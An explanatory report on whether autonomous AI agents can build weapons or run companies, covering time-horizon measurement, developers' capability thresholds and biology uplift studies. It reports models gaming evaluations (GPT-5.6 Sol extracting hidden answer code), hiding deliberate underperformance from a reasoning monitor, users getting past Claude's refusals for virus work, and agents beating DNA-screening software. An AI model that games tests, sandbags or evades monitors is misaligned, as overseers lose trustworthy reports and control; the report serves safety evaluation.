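# Whether autonomous AI systems can build weapons and run companies, and how to judge whether those companies are aligned

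## Background: autonomous AI systems, weapons and companies

An autonomous AI system carries out a project over many steps without a person deciding or correcting each one. AI safety researchers ask how far such systems could get with two kinds of project. The first is making a dangerous artefact, meaning a physical or digital thing that can cause mass harm, such as a biological weapon or an attack program. The second is starting and running a company. Since a business can make money and still do harm, there is also the question of how to judge whether a company is aligned if AI systems make most of its operating decisions. A company is aligned if its conduct agrees with its owner's intent, the law or some other stated standard.

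### From language model to agent to team

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can explain how to register a business but can't register one. An AI agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model a goal, such as finding a supplier for a part at under four dollars apiece, and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account and perhaps a payment card. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on time or text. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, an agent on a long job keeps notes in files and reads them back later.

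An agent's performance depends on its scaffold as well as its model. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested five models on the same tasks on two software platforms when it revised its test suite in January. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the older platform, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them better. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and a better set-up may raise the score without any change to the model.

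Several agents make a team when they have different roles and a way to communicate, such as passing messages or sharing files. Often they are copies of one model with different instructions, tools and notes. One copy might split the goal into jobs and assign them, while others search, write code or answer customers, and another checks the work. This lets agents work in parallel and read only what they need for their own part. They can also have different permissions, so the agent that reads strangers' emails doesn't need access to the payment card. However, details get lost at each handover, and one agent can build on another's mistake. A team of this kind with a common goal is an AI organisation. An AI-run company is a business in which one or more agents make most of the operating decisions, regardless of who legally owns it.

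### Degrees of autonomy, and uplift

Engineers ranked levels of automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) uses five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency stop.

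Three broader levels of autonomy matter for weapons and companies. A system may only advise, while a person does everything. It may act but wait for approval of consequential steps, such as a payment. Or it may act under a general directive ("make this shop profitable") and decide the rest itself. The line between the last two is blurry because approval can become a formality. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver level. A manager who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day, for example, has no more influence than an observer.

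The same term can mean different things on different scales of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the "consultant" is the AI, not the user. The compendium also relays a judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Feng and colleagues place two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at their top level. This disagreement is mostly about words, because Feng and colleagues' levels describe who can intervene, and a weak agent can run with nobody intervening even though it will fail.

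Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the help available without it. It can be large even when the system's autonomy is modest. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of AI research at the developer Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited most of the acceleration to AI, largely used as an assistant by human researchers. Staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates that agents working alone finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would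 take four to eight. For weapons, uplift and autonomy call for different safeguards. Refusing dangerous requests and screening customers can limit uplift to a malicious person, but when an agent is carrying out the project itself, the controls have to apply to its tools, money and permissions.

### Why ask about weapons and companies together

Making a weapon and running a company test autonomy in similar ways, though the activities themselves have little in common. Both are long projects that include research, planning, purchasing, building or producing something, and fixing what goes wrong. They require money, materials and other people, who may refuse, cheat, ask questions or go to the police. Both also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so a model that can answer every exam question about brewing might still be unable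 to run a brewery.

Question-and-answer tests predict poorly whether an agent can complete a long project, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a project has fifty steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds in 0.95^50 of attempts, or about 8%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 60%. If the agent stays at 95% but notices every failure and retries once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the project succeeds about 88% of the time. Real steps aren't equally difficult or independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But they suggest that catching and repairing errors, which single-question tests don't measure, matters as much as avoiding them.

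Mistakes are also easier to repair when running a company than when building a weapon. A company that runs a bad advertisement loses a little money and tries another, but a failed attempt to buy controlled materials may end a weapons project. Researchers cannot study the two in the same way either. Anyone may give an agent a small budget and a lawful shop and watch the whole attempt, as several groups have done with real money, but no responsible organization would let an agent build a weapon to find out whether it can. Evidence on weapons therefore covers separate stages rather than a whole attempt. Evidence from companies can fill some of the gaps, such as whether agents can budget, negotiate and sustain a plan for months, but it has no bearing on laboratory skill.

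### Where the company test came from

The idea of using a business as a test of AI goes back to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, which chatbots can do by imitation. Suleyman's version is meant to measure whether an AI can set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks. As Fortune (2023) described it, the AI starts with $100,000 and has to make $1 million. It must devise an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and list it for sale.

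The proposal has obvious gaps as a measurement. A tenfold return depends on luck and the market, most competent people would fail to achieve it, and one success would not show whether the system was skilled or had happened on a lucky product. Still, the proposal moved attention from what a system can say to what it can get done despite real-world obstacles.

A year later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put organisations at the top of its own scale. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown staff five levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. PYMNTS, drawing on the same report, adds that OpenAI then placed itself at the first level and close to the second.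 It describes an "agent" as able to spend several days acting on a user's behalf, and level five as AI that can do the work of an organisation. As reported, the levels are brief descriptions without tests, and the fifth does not specify the size of the organisation, the kind of work it does, or how many people are still involved.

### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizon is the most widely used attempt to put a number on autonomy. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

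P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the agent's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon lies at h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's revision of January 2026 put GPT-4, from 2023, at under 4 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, with a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March that affected its measurements.)

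The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human standard is modest; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares it to a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because separate workers could divide them up. This distinction matters for companies because a year of answering customers consists of many short tasks, while a year of managing a business is much closer to one long task, in which March's decisions depend on what went wrong in January.

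The measure is now unreliable for the most capable models. A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model fails, and the January suite had few left. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the rest are estimates. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

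METR has since tried to raise the ceiling. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models did worse where success takes judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Longer tasks help with the ceiling, but they do not provide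 a way to score work that only an expert can mark.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

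The larger problem for weapons and companies is that the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute lengths. Agents also do worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that the charts badly overstate what AI does in real work. OpenAI's figures support this, since a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that the task length at which AI succeeds half the time is a few hours at most, well short of 16. The comparison is rough because the tasks, scoring and human context all differ, but it is a reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of a company's work. Nor should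 the figure be read as two days of work in a laboratory.

### Capability and propensity

Everything so far concerns capability, meaning what a system can do. Propensity, meaning what it tends to do when given the chance, needs a different kind of test. To establish a capability, evaluators give the agent good tools and clear encouragement. Repeated success shows that the agent has the capability, but failure may only mean that the set-up was poor. To estimate a propensity, evaluators need to measure how often a behaviour appears across ordinary circumstances. The result can change with the wording of the instructions or with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

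In practice, an agent's capability is hard to measure separately from its conduct. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the agent cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on the same simple scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Such cheating is evidence about the agent's conduct, although METR (2026) noted that the scaffold's prompts, as well as the model's own propensities, may have influenced the rate. METR also reported that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these runs. Counting cheating as success overstates the skill the task was meant to measure, while counting it as failure may understate what the agent could do within the rules.

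A good capability result also doesn't show how a system will behave. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks relevant to AI research, and stated that it did not attempt in its summary to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. The formal thresholds at which developers promise stronger safeguards also depend mainly on capability. Capability is a defensible starting point for judging weapons risk, because a malicious user can supply the intent that the model lacks, but it is not enough for judging a company. An agent that reached $1 million by taking payment for goods it never shipped would meet the terms of Suleyman's test.

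## Capability thresholds and which have been crossed

A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which an AI developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. Naming it in advance matters because a developer with a finished model has a commercial reason to call it safe. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three were voluntary at first, and the companies have since rewritten them several times.

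### How a threshold works

A complete threshold has five parts: a threat scenario, the ability the scenario requires, a proxy test for that ability, the test result that triggers action, and the safeguard required at that point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a full example, the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI considers a scenario in which a novice creates a known biological threat with a model's help. It hypothesizes that novices mostly get stuck in the laboratory, where they lack tacit knowledge and can't work out why an experiment failed. It therefore uses four sets of questions about laboratory work as a proxy for how well a model can help with troubleshooting. It sets the cut-off for three of them at roughly the 80th percentile of human experts, and bases the cut-off for the tacit-knowledge set on the experts' most common answers.

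| Question set | Questions | Expert cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High. That level requires safeguards to be in place before release, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations.

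Astra's three passes out of four are less solid than they appear. It passes the tacit-knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts them that way because a refusal may hide knowledge, but this makes the adjusted score an upper bound. OpenAI also suspects that the tacit-knowledge and unpublished-protocol sets are now too easy to be informative and may retire them, which would leave one pass and one fail. All four sets test written answers, so OpenAI acknowledges that studies of novices in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

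### Three frameworks compared

The table lists the current documents: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | One threshold for known weapons, another for novel ones | High for help to novices with known threats; Critical for help to experts with novel ones, or a full engineering cycle without a human | A risk domain since 2024 |
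| Cyber attack | No threshold | High and Critical | A risk domain since 2024 |
| AI research | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | High and Critical, under "AI self-improvement" | A domain that now includes misalignment |
| Autonomy | No separate threshold; covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A subject of research, without High or Critical levels | Partly covered under misalignment |

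Anthropic and OpenAI describe the lower weapons level in much the same way. Anthropic's version covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The companies' upper levels differ more. Anthropic's upper level covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, working on a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it by replacing a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. This scenario always involves a human team, but a model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention, so that level explicitly covers an autonomous weapons project.

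For cyber attack, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways to reach Critical. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal. Anthropic has not published a level of cyber ability at which particular safeguards become mandatory, but it still restricts cyber use. It released its latest model in November in two forms. The widely available one, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk tasks such as writing exploits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, for approved organisations.

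Anthropic's AI research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count by itself, because it may not double the pace of progress.

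Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, defined as levels at which, without mitigation, a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, according to an update to its announcement of the September revision (Google DeepMind, 2025). The newsletter frontierrisk considers these new levels an improvement but finds the new governance section thin (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

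### The latest findings

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its recent leading models are above CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, explains that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, describes the judgement that the model was below CB-2 as held "with some uncertainty".

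Mythos 5.2 is the newest case, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of trials in which expert teams worked with the model. No team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees with the decision but wants to know what numerical result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. In terms of the five parts, CB-2 has a detailed scenario and serious tests, but no public cut-off.

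The safeguards can change while the finding stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer than Fable 5.1 did, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, the cuts are good for biologists. But outsiders can't tell from a CB-1 label how much a model will refuse.

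In under a year, OpenAI went from planning for models that might reach its High threshold for cyber attack to concluding that one had reached Critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was then unreleased. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification, though OpenAI had already tightened its controls and paused work that did not meet them. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet the threshold, after the model built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system using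 previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models that reach its Critical threshold during development as well as after release, because a misaligned model could do damage even without a malicious customer. The company encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated the model more strictly, monitored all its tool use and delayed parts of its training. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

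By the companies' own accounts, no model has reached an AI research threshold. OpenAI places Astra below High in self-improvement. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. The November decision on Mythos 5.2 is more contentious. METR had just estimated the acceleration of research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, and thezvi argues that Anthropic cannot confidently place itself below a threshold of 2 given that estimate. He acknowledges that the estimate refers to a newer internal model of roughly similar ability. His objection to Anthropic's confidence is sound because the range includes values above 2, but it doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold.

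### Precaution and demonstrated ability

These findings differ in strength even where the labels look alike, so they shouldn't be counted together as crossed thresholds. Astra's Critical rating in cyber attack is based on things the model did. Its High rating in biology is based on exam-style questions and a decision to err on the side of caution, and nobody has shown that a novice with Astra could make a biological weapon. OpenAI's phrase in August, "cannot rule out", is weaker still, because it describes the limits of the tests as much as the ability of the model.

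Precaution still makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary refusal. Wrongly placing a model below a threshold is also a concern, because findings that a model is below one are getting harder to support. When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold in February, it conceded that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

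A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can hide deliberate underperformance, not that it tends to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested.

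### The missing threshold for running a business

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for starting or running a company. The closest categories concern autonomy, which all three developers once gave more prominence. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning an AI's ability to copy itself, keep itself running and adjust to obstacles. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this to a "checkpoint", which led to further evaluation but did not automatically raise the safeguards. It made the change because it thought the abilities it had first described would not justify the next level of protection. Anthropic's July 2026 policy no longer includes replication among its thresholds.

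OpenAI took a similar course. Its 2023 beta framework tracked "Model autonomy" as a full risk category alongside cybersecurity, weapons and persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, listed autonomy as its own domain. The risk it described was an AI that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. That comes close to running a business, because the computers have to be paid for. Version 3.1 of the DeepMind framework instead treats misalignment and AI research together.

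Some existing thresholds would cover part of what an AI-run company does. Anthropic's category for high-stakes settings applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects this category to matter first inside AI developers and later in government and elsewhere. An AI managing a power company might qualify one day, but one managing a chain of gift shops would not, even if it behaved badly.

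A separate threshold for the ability to run a company would have some advantages. A company can acquire money, suppliers, employees and legal standing, and use them for almost any purpose. An AI running one might be able to pay a biologist for expertise it lacks, and tests of its own knowledge of biology won't detect that ability. Business ability is also easier to measure than weapons ability, because evaluators can lawfully watch an entire attempt to run a business.

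OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk suggest why developers haven't adopted a threshold for running companies. A tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. An AI's ability to run a profitable bakery is measurable, but it creates no severe or new danger, and courts and regulators can respond if the AI cheats customers. It is also unclear what safeguard crossing the threshold would trigger. Developers want to sell models that can do commercial work, and the threshold would soon become a formality if every useful agent crossed it.

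The case against a threshold is convincing for ordinary commercial skill but weaker for a business that its owner can't stop. If an AI could earn enough to pay for its own computing, move its operations when a supplier cut it off, and continue after its owner tried to shut it down, its business could be irremediable in OpenAI's sense, and arguably net new. A threshold for that combination of abilities would be narrower than "can run a company" and would exclude the bakery. Testing only for replication could miss this combination, because an AI that copies itself but can't pay its bills won't last long unless it steals computing.

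### Developers as their own judges

A more general objection is that a developer writes the threshold, chooses the test, interprets the result and can change the wording afterwards. The clearest case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other developers do not.

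Anthropic now firmly commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that have reached the AI research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors that could soon match it have good safety measures, and its own are worse. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic wrote in April that it remains free to pause in that case, but it hasn't promised to.

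A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the original had clearly been presented as unconditional. Anthropic has also changed the threshold definitions, revising CB-2 in May and the AI research threshold in July. Under the July text, a constant overall pace does not count, even if AI tools are all that prevents a slowdown. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI keeps it constant, the threshold is not crossed even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable aim, but the company made this decision while its own models were approaching the threshold.

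Anthropic's main reply is that safety depends on all developers together. If careful companies stop while others continue, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be right for future models, so it now prefers a reasoned argument about risk to a fixed list of controls. GovAI, which researches AI governance, accepts part of this in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and it values the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. But it notes that the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic discloses about itself, and it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

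The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, and an outside firm is to check each year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Otherwise, a full outside review is required only if the report both omits important information and covers a model past the AI research threshold. Anthropic's own finding that it is below that threshold therefore also means that this requirement does not apply.

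Developers have slowed down at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened its safeguards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms that it is holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 30, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution, not a response to any incident. These delays are evidence that the frameworks are not only for show, but the objection about control remains, since each company decides for itself when to resume. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

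### What the law requires

Some of this is now required by law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply, calls for a written safety framework with defined levels of risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, explain how they set and assess their thresholds, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

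Neither system specifies where the capability thresholds should be. Under the California law, a developer risks a penalty if it breaks its published promise, but to weaken the promise it mainly has to publish and justify the change. Anthropic covers such duties in separate compliance documents because the law defines catastrophic risk differently from Anthropic's own policy. California's definition includes theft or extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident causes more than a billion dollars in damage. An AI-run company that stole on that scale would fall under the law, although no developer's framework has a threshold for the ability to run a company.

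## Physical weapons: from knowledge to a working device

Thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 summarize a model's ability in a single finding, but a weapons project involves very different jobs. Somebody has to choose an aim, find the relevant knowledge and make a plan. Then they must obtain materials and equipment, do the physical work, and correct it when it fails. Finally, they must test the result, produce enough of it and deliver it. AI already helps a good deal with the early stages and much less with the later ones.

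No AI system is known to have gone through these stages alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, bought biological materials, made a dangerous organism in unsupervised experiments or released one. Most tests of the individual stages concern biology.

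### Why one hard step can hold back a whole project

The earlier fifty-step calculation gave every step the same chance of success. For n independent steps of unequal difficulty, the project's chance is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and so on. Take two projects of ten steps, with invented numbers. In one, every step has a 0.9 chance of success, so P = 0.9^10, or about 0.35. In the other, nine steps have a 0.99 chance and one has a 0.1 chance, so P = 0.99^9 × 0.1, or about 0.09. The average chance per step is almost the same in both, yet the uneven project succeeds about a quarter as often.

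P cannot exceed the chance of completing the hardest step. If an AI system made the nine easy steps certain, the uneven project's chance of success would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10. If the system instead raised the chance of completing the hard step from 0.1 to 0.5, the project's chance of success would rise to 0.46. By this bottleneck argument, a model that can answer any question about biology adds little if the main obstacle is laboratory work.

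The argument weakens if people can try again. Ten independent attempts at the hard step give a 65% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9^10), which raises the whole project's chance of success to about 60%. Having another way around the hard step has a similar effect. But retries help only when attempts fail by chance, and a team that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail the same way next time. Attempts can also get a team caught. If each try carries a 20% risk of being caught before it can succeed, a team with unlimited tries gets past the hard step only about 29% of the time.

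The formula also leaves out how many people try. If ten times as many people tried because AI convinced them a project was feasible, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold even if P stayed the same.

### Aim, knowledge and plan

So far, people have chosen the goals that AI systems work toward. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In each, researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, and some found ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a developer can't always tell a weapons project from a vaccine project by reading the requests. The article also describes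 an alleged plot in India whose members consulted chatbots, though it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

An agent could also develop a dangerous aim without a malicious user. Homeland Security News Wire warns that, in the future, agents with broad research goals, outside tools and weak oversight might take dangerous actions that nobody requested.

AI has improved most at finding and using knowledge. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early studies. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a slight, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone. RAND, a research organisation, found that attack plans were not significantly more or less viable when teams wrote them with a language model. But in early 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues tested newer models by giving novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.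 Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

Agents can also do some of this digital work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three tasks that require both biology and programming: writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA for assembly, and getting past the software that screens DNA orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. These results, like Astra's high score on written questions about virology troubleshooting, show that anyone with access to such a model can easily get expert-level knowledge. They don't show that a novice can spot the model's mistakes or carry out its correct instructions.

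Planning is harder to score because nobody can safely test whether a dangerous plan works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon. Some used an early version of Reflection's model, Beam, and others used a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful protocol should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the trial does not show that there is none. It also involved only one pathogen and no laboratory work.

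Expert teams working with Mythos 5.2 received low feasibility scores. This is somewhat reassuring about new kinds of weapon, but the scores don't measure how much the model helps with known ones.

Design is the step where AI has gone furthest beyond giving advice. In August 2026, Science published a study by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI designed complete genomes for 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could lead to new treatments. The study shows that a model can design a whole working virus, at least a simple one, but skilled scientists chose the target, made the genomes and tested them. Designing a virus that spreads among people would be a different problem, and there would be no safe way to collect the kind of test results that made this study succeed.

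Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise in such work and doesn't remove the need for it. If she is right, the largest gains go to organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. Their bottlenecks are different from a novice's, so a trial with novices may miss the risk these organisations pose.

The outside checks at these early stages are mostly developers' safeguards, which depend on the developer controlling the model. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can avoid most of those safeguards, so the checks on physical goods are more important.

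### Materials and equipment

An agent can compare suppliers, write to them and place orders, but a supplier can refuse the order. A seller of controlled goods may have to establish who the buyer is, what the goods are for and where they are going. A registered company can provide this information more easily than an individual can.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best example of such a check. Laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence to a manufacturer, which makes the DNA and ships it. The manufacturer verifies the customer and uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. Staff investigate anything suspicious before shipping. The check works however well the buyer understands the science, so it is useful against people who learned it from AI.

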